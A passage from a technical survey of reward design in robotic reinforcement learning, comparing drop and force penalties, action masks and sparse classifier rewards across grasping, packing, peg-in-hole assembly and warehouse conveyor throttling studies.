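The size of the penalty varies widely in later work. *Progressive Transfer Learning for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation with Multi-Fingered Anthropomorphic Hand* (2023) uses 500 for dropping one of the balls that the hand moves around its palm and 100 for dropping a cube, while *MoDex* (2024) uses 5. *In-Hand Re-grasp Manipulation with Passive Dynamic Actions via Imitation Learning* (2023) uses the largest penalty, 10,000, and calls it a critical setting. Its reward on all other steps is minus the distance between the object and its goal, and a distance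 above 200 mm counts as a drop. The drop penalty therefore equals the total penalty for 50 steps at 200 mm from the goal if the formula takes millimeters, or 50,000 steps if it takes meters.

Some researchers have tried to reward a good hold directly. *Stable In-hand Manipulation with Finger Specific Multi-agent Shadow Reward* (2023) notes that earlier work relied on a huge penalty for drops and rarely studied dense rewards for how the hand holds the object. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) keeps a drop penalty but adds a reward for preserving the quality of the initial grasp. It gives its main reward of 45 only after the object has stayed within tolerance of the target pose for 20 steps in a row, so the policy gets almost no reward if the object passes through that pose while falling. *UniCross* (2026) also includes a drop penalty among several terms for stable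 and efficient movement.

*Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023) starts training with explicit reward terms for drops and successes, then switches to a reward based only on changes in the cube's position and orientation. The position term still penalizes drops, because a falling cube moves away from its proper position. The simpler reward is easier to interpret, and a cap on the reward per step discourages the policy from specializing in a few favorable simulated conditions.

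Unfamiliar shapes remain hard to handle under any of these designs. The controller in *Visual Dexterity* (2022) could turn many new objects with a real robot hand, but it dropped a duck-shaped one in 56% of trials.

### Pushing without the option to wait

Before a robot can grip an object in a pile, it may have to clear some space around it. Sarantopoulos, Kiatos and colleagues (2019), in *Split Deep Q-Learning for Robust Object Singulation*, trained a robot finger to do this by pushing the target or its neighbors until the target had 3 cm of clearance. The robot received a reward of 10 for success and −10 for pushing the target off the table or accidentally hitting an object while moving into position. It received −5 for a push that moved nothing and −1 for any other push. An episode ended after a reward of 10 or −10, or after 20 pushes.

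With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10, the break-even probability of a fall would be 50% if the robot could wait without a penalty, but this robot has to push at every step. At the study's discount factor of 0.9, 20 harmless pushes bring a total discounted penalty of about 8.8. Compared with stalling in this way, a decisive push is worth making as long as the chance of a fall is below (10 + 8.8)/20, or 94%, so the robot has much less reason to be cautious than the equal reward and penalty suggest.

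The reward also comes close to the termination trap. Stalling with harmless pushes brings a penalty of 8.8, only slightly less than the penalty for pushing the target off the table. Stalling with empty pushes would bring a penalty of about 44, so a robot that had learned no better alternative would get a higher reward by causing a collision at once.

The trained policy freed the target from the surrounding objects in 88.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes, using about three pushes per success. A person choosing from the same 16 pushes succeeded in 95% of 100 scenes. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 75% of 40 scenes. Sarantopoulos and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in locating the target, noisy data and differences between simulated and real physics. They don't report falls separately from other failures, so the results don't show how well the robot learned to keep objects on the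 table.

In harder scenes, where the objects often had similar heights, the robot could also use a long push that started outside the pile. Each long push carried a penalty of 5 because it takes longer, but success still rose from 59.6% to 83.4%. The robot still gains when a penalty of 5 leads to a reward of 10, so a moderate penalty on a slow action need not stop a robot from using it.

### A throw scored in milliseconds

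A sorting robot can save time by throwing an object into a bin instead of carrying it there, but some throws miss. A designer could give accuracy and speed separate weights, and the choice of weights would strongly affect the policy. Louette, Lambrechts and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Improve Delta Robot Throws for Sorting Scrap Metal*, avoided this choice by measuring both in time. Their robot is a fast arm that hangs over a conveyor and grips scrap metal between two jaws. For each piece, the policy makes one decision, which sets the speed, the release point and the point where the arm stops. The reward is

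R = b − t if the piece lands in the bin,
R = −t if it misses,

where t is the duration of the throw and b is the time ordinary pick-and-place would need to carry the same piece to the same bin. A small neural network estimates b during training.

In simulation, placing a piece took 180 ms on average, and throws by the policy with the highest reward took 107 ms. A successful throw therefore earns 180 − 107 = +73, and a miss earns −107. Placing the piece would earn 180 − 180 = 0, so throwing is better than placing when its average reward is positive. If p is the probability of a miss, b is the placing time and t is the throwing time, the average reward is (1 − p)b − t. Throwing breaks even with placing when p = 1 − t/b, or about 41% here. Distant bins have a larger b, so the reward also encourages the harder throws.

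The formula still assumes that a miss only wastes time, which is about right if the piece falls back onto the belt and the robot can pick it up again. If the piece lands in a neighboring bin, it contaminates metal that the plant has already sorted. The designer then has to add a penalty, which is easier to set by asking how much robot time a contaminated bin is worth than by choosing a weight arbitrarily.

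In simulation, the policy landed 89.0% of its throws, and its average reward was 57 ms. A policy trained with another algorithm, PPO, landed 89.3% but took 123 ms per throw, and its average reward was only 43 ms. On the real robot, the first policy landed 62 of 75 throws (82.7%). These throws took 332 ms on average, 48 ms less than placing, which never missed.

Louette and colleagues present this as a 13% gain in cycle time, but by their own formula it is a small loss. Placing took 380 ms, so the average reward was roughly 0.827 × 380 − 332 = −18 ms. Throwing delivered about 2.5 pieces per second of movement, compared with about 2.6 for placing. With only 75 throws, the true success rate could still be above the 87% needed to break even. But the comparison covers only the movement after a successful grip, and each miss also wastes the time spent gripping.

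The reward formula is sound, but the times in the simulator did not match the hardware. Throwing saved 41% of the placing time in simulation but only 13% on the real robot, where throwing and placing both took much longer. The reward therefore allowed more misses in training than the time saved on the real line would justify. The obvious next step would be to use times measured on the real robot in the formula.

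### Taking the top parcel first

When a robot unloads a stack, a bad pick can bring down other parcels. Giammarino, Giammarino and Pearce (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Robotic Unloading from Visual Observations*, simulated an industrial arm with a suction gripper in front of 42 identical cubes. A failed pick earned nothing, and a successful one earned

1 + 2z,

where z is the height of the pick. With heights in meters, a parcel at 1.5 m earns 4 and one at 0.25 m earns 1.5.

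The reward has no explicit penalty for a collapse. If parcels fall out of the robot's reach, the program removes them and skips one step for each. An episode has 42 steps, one for each parcel, so the robot loses the reward it could have earned for every parcel that fell.

In this simulation, the height bonus favors a careful unloading order and is unlikely to mislead the robot. If the robot unloads every parcel without a collapse, it collects the same total bonus in any order, apart from discounting. A parcel that falls but stays within reach earns a smaller bonus because it lies lower.

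That argument fails if the robot has time for only part of the load. It would then give up a certain pick at 0.25 m for one at 1.5 m that fails 60% of the time, because the expected reward is higher (0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1.5). Height is also a poor guide to stability in a disorderly pile. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) compared ways of ranking packages for Amazon's robots, with more than a million picks for each. Taking the highest package first succeeded in 92.2% of picks, compared with 93.7% for ranking by a learned estimate of success. They suggest that a preference for height can select tall but unstable packages, a problem that tests with identical cubes in a neat stack can't reveal.

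Giammarino and colleagues combined the bonus with a soft version of an action mask. The mask adds 100 to the estimated value of every pick within the arm's reach, so the robot rarely tries picks beyond that reach. Both changes improved learning, and they worked best together. At its peak, the best of six runs with both changes picked 99% of the parcels over three episodes, but training was unstable.

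A mask can also solve a more ordinary problem than safety. *Container Unloading via Reinforcement Learning* (Rüdiger, Schenke and Weber, May 2026) simulates containers with 800 to 1,000 neatly stacked boxes. The policy receives the positions of 128 nearby boxes and chooses one. The simulator then applies a lifting force to that box that is too weak to raise a second box as well. If the chosen box moves at least 20 cm, the simulator removes it from the container and the policy earns +1. Otherwise, the policy earns −1 and the container stays as it was.

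Because a failed lift changes nothing, a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation would try the same box forever. The mask prevents this deadlock by removing each failed box from the options until another pick succeeds, but it contains no information about which boxes are safe to lift.

The size of the penalty doesn't affect the best policy in this task. The robot has to choose a box at every step, and the discount factor is 0, so the best choice is always the box it is most likely to lift, whether the penalty for a failure is 1 or 100.

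After 20 million training steps, the policy succeeded in about 60% of its picks, compared with 20% for random choice. Rüdiger and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a rule that always takes the highest box would be optimal in these neat stacks. They chose an easy task to test the approach and hope to move on to disorderly piles, where good rules are harder to write. One of their proposals is to give partial credit for choosing a high box even if the robot can't lift it yet, but in disorderly piles this would have the same weakness as a height bonus.

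### Packing boxes with a penalty or a mask

Before a robot lets go of a box, a program can estimate whether the box will stand, so stacking is a good task for comparing penalties with masks. In *Online 3D Bin Packing with Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, She and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to pack boxes that arrive one at a time. The policy must place each box as it arrives and can't move it later. The reward for a placement is ten times the share of the bin's volume that the box fills.

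A placement counts as stable if the boxes below support more than 60% of the new box's base and all four corners, more than 80% and three corners, or more than 95% of the base. During training, one part of the neural network learns to predict a feasibility mask, a map of the positions that satisfy this rule. The program multiplies the probability of every other position by 0.001, which Zhao and colleagues found worked better in training than multiplying by zero. The training objective also penalizes the total probability of forbidden positions.

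For comparison, another policy was trained with the same volume reward, but instead of the mask, an unstable placement earned −1 and ended the episode. On one test set, the masked policy packed 17.5 boxes per bin and filled 66.9% of the space, so an average box was worth about 0.38. With the penalty alone, placing such a box is worthwhile if the chance of instability is below 0.38/1.38, or 28%. Ending the episode also forfeits the reward from later boxes, which is large when the bin is empty and almost zero when it is nearly full. The reward therefore discourages risky placements much less for the last boxes, although a box that topples at the top of the stack causes a warehouse about as much trouble as one that topples earlier.

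The masked policy filled the bin much better than the penalized policy, though the paper shows this in a graph and gives no number for the penalized policy. With the mask, 99.5% of placements satisfied the rule. The penalized policy still made unsafe placements "every now and then" in testing, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a penalty cannot guarantee safety as their method does.

The evidence favors the mask, but it covers only one penalty size. A larger penalty might have reduced the unsafe placements, though the policy might then have learned more slowly. "Guarantee" is also too strong a word for 99.5%. At 17.5 boxes per bin, about 8% of bins will contain at least one forbidden placement if errors are independent. The support rule depends only on the size of the new box and the heights of the stack, so a program could prevent these errors by checking the rule exactly before each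 placement.

In separate tests, a policy trained with neither the mask nor the two training terms that accompany it packed two boxes on average and filled 7.8% of the bin. Restoring both terms and the mask prediction, without using the prediction to change the action probabilities, raised this to 27.9%. The full method, which also steers the policy away from positions predicted to be unstable, reached 66.9%, so steering helped much more than prediction alone.

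### Soft boxes and a mask trained on physics

The support rule treats all boxes as rigid, but a heavy box can crush a soft one below it even if the heavy box's whole base is supported. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference*. A policy has to stack 40 boxes on a pallet, half of them soft and light and half hard and dense. At each step it chooses one of five visible boxes, one of six orientations and a position, which makes 18,750 possible actions.

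For each stable placement, the agent receives a reward equal to the fraction of the available volume that the box fills. If the stack becomes unstable, the agent receives nothing for that placement and the episode ends. Toppling has no negative reward, so the agent loses only the reward it could have received from that placement and later ones.

Zhang and colleagues train the mask alongside the policy. A physics simulator reconstructs pallets from recent episodes and tries the next box at every position, with small random errors in placement. A neural network learns from the results to predict which positions are stable. When the policy chooses a forbidden position, the program moves the box to the nearest permitted one, so the system combines a mask with a projection. The training data includes every pallet that collapsed and a tenth of the others, so the network trains on many of its own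 mistakes.

| Method | Space filled | Episodes that ended in instability |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, no mask | 18% | 100% |
| Trained policy, support rule from Zhao and colleagues | 26% | 95% |
| Physics-trained mask, random position | 41% | 5% |
| Physics-trained mask, random choice of box | 53% | 14% |
| Physics-trained mask, trained policy | 68% | 1% |

Without a mask, the policy never learned to avoid collapses, even though each one cut off its future reward. Choosing positions at random from those allowed by the physics-trained mask filled more than twice as much space as that policy did. Training a policy with the mask improved results much further, and the full system stacked all 40 boxes in 65% of episodes. In most of the other episodes, it ran out of permitted positions, which is a much less serious failure than a collapsed stack.

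The main weakness of masks is that the test behind them may not cover the ways real goods fail, so an engineer who relies on a mask has to check the test for such gaps. In the packing study, placements that satisfied the support rule counted as stable by definition. With soft boxes, the same rule allowed placements that brought down the stack in 95% of episodes.

A mask trained on physics also needs each box's size, density and softness as inputs. In a test on a real arm, printed tags identified each box, and the robot looked up these properties. A warehouse that doesn't know what is in its parcels would have to measure or guess them. In the test, the robot stacked nine boxes without a collapse and filled 70% of the space, while a planner with the support rule put a hard box on a soft one after five placements. The test was too small to show how often the stacks would hold in daily use.

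### The failures that Amazon counts

Amazon's Robin robotic arms handle unpredictable goods like these, using suction cups to pick packages from a pile on a conveyor and put them on small mobile robots. Amazon's published systems for these arms rank or adjust possible picks with models trained on the results of earlier picks. They do not use RL, so they provide no evidence about how a drop penalty affects it, but they do show what a working operation has to count.

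The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues distinguishes three types of failure. In a planning failure, the robot finds no pick that it can reach without a collision. In a holding failure, it fails to hold and transfer the package, for instance by dropping it. In a multi-pick failure, it moves more than one package at once. Their model, trained on about 395,000 picks, predicts whether a pick will succeed, and the robot tries the most promising feasible one. In a test with about 180,000 picks, using the model to choose between packages that were equally clear of others on top raised the success rate from 95.0% to 96.2%. A fleet of robots used this method to move more than 200 million packages.

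*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that adjusts the position and rotation of a proposed pick to raise its predicted chance of success. The paper compares a million of the system's picks, made in workcells that resemble Amazon's operations, with a million picks by the earlier method. Missed picks, in which the package does not reach the mobile robot, fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. Multi-picks rose from 0.84% to 0.89%, and cases without a feasible pick stayed at about 4.5%. Only missed picks improved, and the underlying model had learned only from them. Li and colleagues suspect that a better grip also makes it easier to lift two packages by accident.

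The severity of a missed pick depends on where the package ends up. If it stays on the conveyor or falls back onto it, the robot tries again and the line loses a little time. If it falls off the conveyor, a person has to step in, the package may block the workcell, and the goods may be damaged. Penalizing both outcomes equally would teach the robot to avoid the first too strongly or the second too weakly.

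The company also has to weigh missed picks against multi-picks. Per million picks, the adjustment avoided about 4,300 missed picks and added about 500 multi-picks, so it is worthwhile unless a multi-pick costs, on average, more than about nine times as much as a missed pick.

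## Parts that jam in robotic assembly

Failure is harder to score in assembly than in a warehouse, where dropped packages can be counted. A stuck part may be only millimeters from its final position, and a push that ruins one connector may be necessary to snap another into place. The reward therefore has to account for force as well as position, unless another part of the system handles force.

### Two points of contact

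If a round peg 8 mm wide is tilted as it enters a hole 8.5 mm wide and 25 mm deep, it soon touches the hole in two places. One side leans on the rim, and the bottom edge on the opposite side presses against the wall. The deeper the peg goes, the less tilt the hole allows. For small angles, the largest possible tilt in radians is about c/l, where c is the clearance (the difference between the two diameters) and l is the depth reached. Here that is 5.7 degrees at a depth of 5 mm and 1.1 degrees at the bottom.

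Friction at these two points can stop the peg in two ways. One is jamming, which the survey *Compare Contact Model-based Control and Contact Model-free Learning* (2019) describes as a state in which the forces and moments on the peg are in the wrong proportions. A hand that pushes down and slightly sideways presses the peg against both contact points. Pushing twice as hard also doubles the friction there, so the peg moves only if the hand changes the direction of its push or twist.

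Wedging is harder to clear. When the peg is only a short way into the hole, the two contact forces can point straight at each other, and the slightly compressed parts then hold the peg even after the hand lets go. For rigid parts, this can happen when the insertion depth l is less than μd, where μ is the coefficient of friction and d is the peg's diameter. At μ = 0.5, an 8 mm peg can wedge in the first 4 mm.

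The usual remedy for a jam is to pull the peg back, straighten it and try again. *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025) calls tight clearance a primary factor in jamming and includes a small retraction before every insertion. Contact can rarely be avoided altogether. *Feature-Based Compliance Control for Peg-in-Hole Assembly with Clearance or Interference Fit* (2021) notes that in an interference fit, where the peg is slightly wider than the hole, the parts always touch and stress is always present. Penalizing all contact force would therefore penalize even correct assembly of these parts.

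### Why distance is a poor guide

Suppose the reward at each step is minus the remaining distance in millimeters, and the peg is stuck 20 mm from the bottom with 100 steps left. Staying there gives a total of −2,000. Pulling back 5 mm and then inserting the peg fully, both at 1 mm per step, gives −415. A failed retry that ends in the same place gives a total only 25 lower than staying put, so retrying raises the expected total if it works more than about 1.6% of the time.

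The reward therefore ranks these policies correctly, but training may never find the better one. Each of the five steps back lowers the reward, and random exploration rarely produces five in a row followed by a straight insertion. Pressing harder raises the reward slightly at once, because the parts bend a little or, in a simulator, the peg sinks into the wall of the hole. If the program measures distance at the hand, the reward also rises when the peg slips in the gripper and the hand moves down without it. Potential-based shaping doesn't solve this, because it preserves the ranking, which was already correct, and still lowers the reward for backing away.

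### IndustReal: a better distance and a better curriculum

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin et al., 2023) trained a widely used research arm entirely in simulation to insert pegs, gears and electrical plugs. The pegs and gears had clearances of about half a millimeter. The work came from NVIDIA and four universities, and several later methods build on it. The policy observes positions but not forces. With a fairly standard setup, it succeeded in only about 12% of simulated insertions. Three changes raised the success rate to 88.6% for pegs and 82.0% for gears.

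One change was the distance itself. The program picks 1,000 points on the peg and looks up how far each one is from the surface the peg would have in its final position. The reward at each step is

R = −log((1/N) Σ φ(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is one of the N points and φ(xᵢ) is its distance from that surface. A round peg that has turned about its own axis still fits this surface perfectly, while a rectangular peg that has turned does not, which is how the real parts behave. The logarithm makes an improvement from 1 mm to 0.1 mm worth as much as one from 10 mm to 1 mm. The reward depends on where the peg is, so moving it back and forth earns nothing extra. A completed insertion adds a bonus.

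Tang and colleagues compared this with three other distances:

| Distance in the reward | Full insertion | At least partial insertion | Final position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points along the peg's axis | 15.4% | 64.4% | 16.3 mm |
| Thirteen points along three axes | 54.2% | 83.8% | 11.7 mm |
| Distance between two point clouds | 1.8% | 47.8% | 31.0 mm |
| Distance from the target surface | 88.6% | 96.6% | 3.8 mm |

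With four points along the axis, the peg entered the hole in most attempts but reached the bottom in fewer than a quarter of those. One would expect this from a reward that scores a stuck peg almost as high as a fully inserted one. However, only the last formula has a logarithm, which puts extra weight on the last millimeters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that weight from the effect of the geometry.

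The second change was the curriculum, the order in which training presents easy and hard starting positions. A standard curriculum starts with the peg already 10 mm inside the hole and raises the starting height as the policy improves. This achieved 32.4% success, compared with 66.8% without a curriculum, probably because the policy became too specialized in pegs that were already partly inserted. Tang and colleagues instead drew each starting height at random between a lower bound and a fixed upper bound 10 mm above the hole. They raised the lower bound by 5 mm when success exceeded 80% and lowered it by 3 mm when success fell below 10%. The policy therefore practiced the whole task from the beginning, with easy starts becoming rarer, and reached 88.6% success.

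### When simulated parts pass through each other

Simulators that run fast enough for RL let solid parts overlap slightly. A policy can profit from this by forcing the peg through the wall of the hole, which brings it closer to the goal without solving the alignment problem. The third change in IndustReal reduces or removes the reward for such runs. After each episode, the program does the following:

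1. It picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg and works out where they are relative to the hole.
2. For each point that lies inside the solid material around the hole, it measures the distance to the nearest surface. The largest of these distances is the overlap d.
3. If d is more than 1 mm, it leaves the episode's return out of the policy update.
4. Otherwise, it multiplies the return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε is a fixed scale.

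The factor is 1 with no overlap, 0.54 when d is half of ε, and 0.24 when d equals ε. Like the scaling that Chane-Sane and colleagues used for their four-legged robot, this scaling works only if returns are positive. If the program measures distance in meters, an average distance of 10 mm gives a step reward of +4.6, and overlap lowers the return as intended. If it uses millimeters, the same distance gives −2.3, and overlap raises the return.

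Tang and colleagues tested each version on 5,000 simulated insertions. Success stayed below 40% when they made no correction, only discarded episodes, or only scaled the returns. Doing both gave 84.9 to 87.6%, depending on how much overlap they allowed in a success. The other three versions remained below 40% even when successes with any amount of overlap counted. A policy that had learned to exploit overlaps should have scored well on that count, so overlaps seem to have disrupted learning more than they inflated the score. It is unclear why neither half of the method works alone.

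On the real arm, the policies fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 attempts and partly inserted it in another 10. Pegs were hardest, with 46 full insertions in 60 attempts. Parts that never entered had almost always slipped in the gripper, and those that stopped partway had almost always wedged. A policy that doesn't measure force is unlikely to detect either problem early.

### FORGE: a force limit that the policy can read

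Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, gave the policy an estimate of the contact force and a limit that it should not exceed. They also added a penalty to the reward:

−β · max(0, F − F_limit),

where F is the size of the contact force and β is the penalty per newton above the limit. Training draws a new limit between 5 and 10 N, so one policy learns to work under many limits and an engineer can change the limit later without retraining. For the peg β is 0.2, and for a gear and a nut it is 0.05.

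With these weights, a force 3.75 N above the limit for the peg, or 15 N above it for the gear and nut, cancels the entire reward for being close to the goal, which is at most 0.75 per step. If a peg is stuck 20 mm from the goal, pressing it 1 mm closer raises the reward by about 0.018 per step by the published formula, but exceeding the limit by just 0.1 N lowers it by 0.02. Forcing the peg closer therefore no longer increases the total reward if it exceeds the limit, although pushing below the limit still carries no penalty.

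A policy can't learn from the penalty how to handle an arm that behaves differently from the simulated one. The controller acts like a spring between the hand and a moving target, so the same action produces a larger force when the spring is stiffer. Noseworthy and colleagues varied the stiffness and the permitted distance to the target during training, so the largest force the arm could command ranged from 6.4 to 20 N. The policy had to use its force readings to stay within the limit.

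They then made 45 attempts with each method on a real arm, with errors of up to 5 mm in the assumed position of the fixed part. The comparison includes their own version of IndustReal:

| Part and method | Success | Time to success | Mean force | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, FORGE | 84% | 2.8 s | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Peg, FORGE without the penalty | 71% | 2.9 s | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
| Peg, IndustReal | 82% | 3.4 s | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |
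| Gear, FORGE | 98% | 3.1 s | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Gear, FORGE without the penalty | 73% | 3.1 s | 9.5 N | 15.7 N |
| Gear, IndustReal | 87% | 8.4 s | 9.8 N | 20.5 N |
| Nut, FORGE | 69% | 11.4 s | 7.8 N | 14.5 N |
| Nut, IndustReal | 36% | 22.3 s | 12.6 N | 22.3 N |

The penalty lowered the mean force without reducing speed or success. It clearly improved success for the gear, but the 13-point difference for the peg could be chance, with 45 attempts each. The table has no row for the nut without the penalty because the nut always slipped out of the gripper. Lowering the arm's stiffness instead of using the penalty was a worse way to reduce force. The mean force on the gear fell to 6.5 N, but success was only 82%.

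The limit is still soft, and average peak forces for all three parts were above 10 N, the highest limit used in training. Those forces may be acceptable for a steel peg, but a fragile part would need a limit well below the force that breaks it, or a separate cutoff.

Noseworthy and colleagues tested a changing force limit on a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N to close. The robot started with a limit of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt it judged unsuccessful. The buckle closed on the third attempt, with the limit at 17.5 N, in nine of ten trials and on the second in the other, so the policy mostly respected the limit. When they set a high limit from the start and varied the starting position more, only six of ten attempts succeeded, because the part slipped in the gripper. A single limit for the whole task doesn't suit the buckle, which needs gentle handling until it is aligned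 and a firm push afterwards.

The robot judged its own success using an extra output trained in simulation on the true outcome. Every peg attempt it stopped early had really succeeded, but only 74% of the nut attempts it stopped early had. A loose nut and a threaded one differ in height by a fraction of a millimeter. A wrong judgment wastes an attempt in FORGE, but it is more serious when the judgment is also the reward.

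### HIL-SERL: paying only for the finished assembly

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained directly on real robots with a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, they first controlled the robot by hand to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart, and the policy received a reward of 1 when this classifier detected a finished assembly and 0 otherwise. The only common penalty was a small one for gripper actions, to stop the robot from opening and closing its gripper needlessly.

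Other parts of the system limit force and encourage speed in place of the missing reward terms. The spring-like controller limits how far its target can move ahead of the hand, which limits force even while the policy explores at random. The discount factor encourages speed by making later successes worth less. In one task, the robot inserts a memory card into a computer's motherboard, acting ten times per second with a discount factor of 0.97. A success after 4.8 seconds, the RL policy's average time, is worth 0.23 at the start, compared with 0.08 after 8.3 seconds, the average for a policy that imitated people. Excessive force also tends to tilt the card in the gripper and spoil the attempt, so the robot loses reward for it indirectly. However, force that wears out a contact without preventing insertion does not reduce the reward.

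A sparse reward gives an untrained policy no guidance, so people provide 20 to 30 demonstrations before training. During training, an operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck, and the algorithm learns from these corrections as well as from the robot's own attempts. Without demonstrations or corrections, success was 0% on all three tasks in the comparison. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 48% for the memory card and 0% for fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms. The full system reached 100% on both. Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping an object in a pan, so corrections seem to matter most when contact can leave the robot stuck.

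The dashboard policy also learned that when the panel got stuck, the arms should lift it to break contact and approach again. A distance reward discourages this maneuver because it moves the panel away from its target, whereas with a sparse reward, backing away only delays the reward.

Luo and colleagues advise against long corrections that repeatedly guide the robot all the way to success, because the algorithm then overestimates how promising the earlier positions were. Short corrections that leave the rest to the robot worked better.

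### How a false positive would pay

Because the reward depends only on the classifier's output, the policy can earn it in any position the classifier labels as finished. Suppose the classifier labels a memory card as inserted when it is resting on top of its slot and seen from a certain angle, and the first reward ends the run. If the robot can reach that position in 2 seconds, the false success is worth 0.54 at the start of the run, more than twice as much as a real insertion after 4.8 seconds. Training would favor the false success just as it favors any faster way of finishing.

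The classifier for this task was 97% accurate. But if it wrongly accepted 3% of images of unfinished work, and these errors were independent, a robot that moved aimlessly for 100 steps would have a 95% chance of earning the reward at least once. Real errors tend to cluster around particular views, but that makes them easier for a policy to reproduce.

Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of false positives and false negatives when necessary, and an operator watching training has a good chance of noticing a card that never goes in. The computer also started up after the robot assembled it, which gave them an independent check. A production line could build such a check into the reward, for example by testing whether current flows through the connector, which is much harder to fake than a camera image.

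### Force limits and force penalties in 2026

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) uses a projection to limit stiffness and a penalty to discourage excessive force. A simulated robot inserts a peg into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees, and the policy adjusts the controller's stiffness during the insertion. Each task sets a permitted stiffness range and a limit between 6.5 and 9 N for the force along the hole. The controller always keeps the stiffness within its range by projecting any value outside it to the nearest permitted one. It can't cap the force in the same way, because force depends on friction and alignment as well as on the command. Instead, the policy takes the force limit as an input and receives a penalty that starts below the limit and grows as the force rises.

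Averaged over five training runs, the policy completed 85.8% of insertions without exceeding the force limit, compared with 50.1% for a fixed stiffness in the middle of the range. The difference between the two treatments shows in the other 14% of insertions, which either failed or exceeded the force limit, whereas no run ever left the permitted stiffness range. These results come only from simulation, where the program knows the hole's exact position.

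The best current comparison on real connectors is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Leverage Compliance*. They combine the sparse reward and human corrections of HIL-SERL with a compliant controller, which gives way when it feels resistance. This combination has a weakness of its own, since the policy can keep pushing against an edge while the controller keeps yielding, and the part stays where it is under load. Their reward is

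r = s − 0.01 − 0.025C − 0.1H,

where s is 1 for a finished assembly and 0 otherwise, and the 0.01 is a penalty for time. C measures how much the policy pushes into the contact while the controller backs away, added up over the step. H looks for the worst moment within the step at which the policy pushes on against a high sideways force. It starts to count at 2 N and counts fully from 3 N. Pushing sideways at full speed against 10 N gives H = 1, so ten such steps would cancel the reward for a finished assembly, before discounting.

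The penalty in FORGE depends only on the size of the force, so a robot that is already backing out of a jam is still penalized while the force remains high. H, by contrast, is zero as soon as the policy moves away from the contact or at right angles to the force. It also ignores vertical force, which the robot needs to seat a connector. Both choices reduce the penalty for correct actions when a part is stuck.

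Across four connector tasks, the system succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts, compared with 78 for the competing method ConRFT and 66 for HIL-SERL. Luo and colleagues reported 100% for HIL-SERL on their own tasks, so a method's success rate on one set of parts doesn't carry over to another. The reward classifier also decided which test attempts counted as successes, so a false positive would have raised both the reward and the reported success rate.

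The competing methods lacked the compliant controller, so only a separate test on an aviation connector isolates the reward. All four versions in it used the controller, with 20 attempts each:

| Reward | Successes | Median steps to success | Median peak sideways force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished assembly and time only | 15 of 20 | 43 | 3.4 N |
| With C | 12 of 20 | 88.5 | 3.0 N |
| With H | 18 of 20 | 46 | 3.4 N |
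| With C and H | 19 of 20 | 33 | 3.3 N |

With so few attempts, the difference between 15 and 19 successes is only suggestive. Adding C alone may even have made the policy too cautious, since its successful attempts took twice as long.

The penalties hardly changed the peak force. HIL-SERL, without the compliant controller, averaged a peak of 9.8 N in its successful attempts on this connector, so most of the reduction in peak force probably came from the controller. The reward had more effect on how long the robot kept pushing. Wang and colleagues added up the sideways force over each attempt, and in the worst tenth of attempts this total was at least 41.9 newton-seconds without the two penalties and at least 6.9 with both.

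## Congestion on conveyors and lost products on packaging lines

A blockage on a conveyor network can stop machines that are working properly, whereas a jammed connector stops one assembly robot. Kato and Okumura (2026) write in *Conveyor Parcel Routing with Order-Contiguous Arrivals* that networks with many merges and splits congest easily. The conveyors can therefore limit a warehouse's output even if the storage system at one end and the workstations at the other are fast.

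Suppose packers finish 60 packages a minute and the sorting belts after them can take 50. In 20 minutes, the surplus fills a stretch of belt with room for 200 packages. The belt then has to stop, and a package bound for an empty exit waits behind one bound for a full exit. A controller can prevent this by throttling, or slowing the release of packages onto the belt. Ten packages a minute still have to wait, but at the packing stations they don't block a merge that other packages need.

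If the reward function only penalizes minutes of congestion, the best policy is to release no packages, because an empty belt never congests. As with other penalties that a controller can avoid by doing nothing, the remedy is to reward inaction less than useful work. The designer can reward each package that gets through or penalize the packages that pile up upstream.

### Amazon's throttling study

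In Amazon's warehouses, SLAM (scan, label, apply, manifest) stations label packages and release them to the conveyors downstream. Each station has several throttle settings, each with a different pause between packages. Warehouses have used hand-written rules to choose the settings, but congestion still occurs often at high volume. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a warehouse's logs to choose the settings instead.

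The policy makes a decision every 15 minutes. Ten stations with five settings each have almost ten million possible combinations. To avoid choosing among them directly, the policy outputs one number per station, the average throttling over the 15 minutes, and the program converts it to the nearest real setting. The policy also observes recent picking and packing activity, which helps it predict how many packages are about to arrive.

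The reward has two parts:

reward = w₁ · R_upstream + w₂ · R_downstream, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The upstream part penalizes the backlog of packages that workers have packed but the stations have not yet labeled. The downstream part penalizes the congestion rate on the conveyors.

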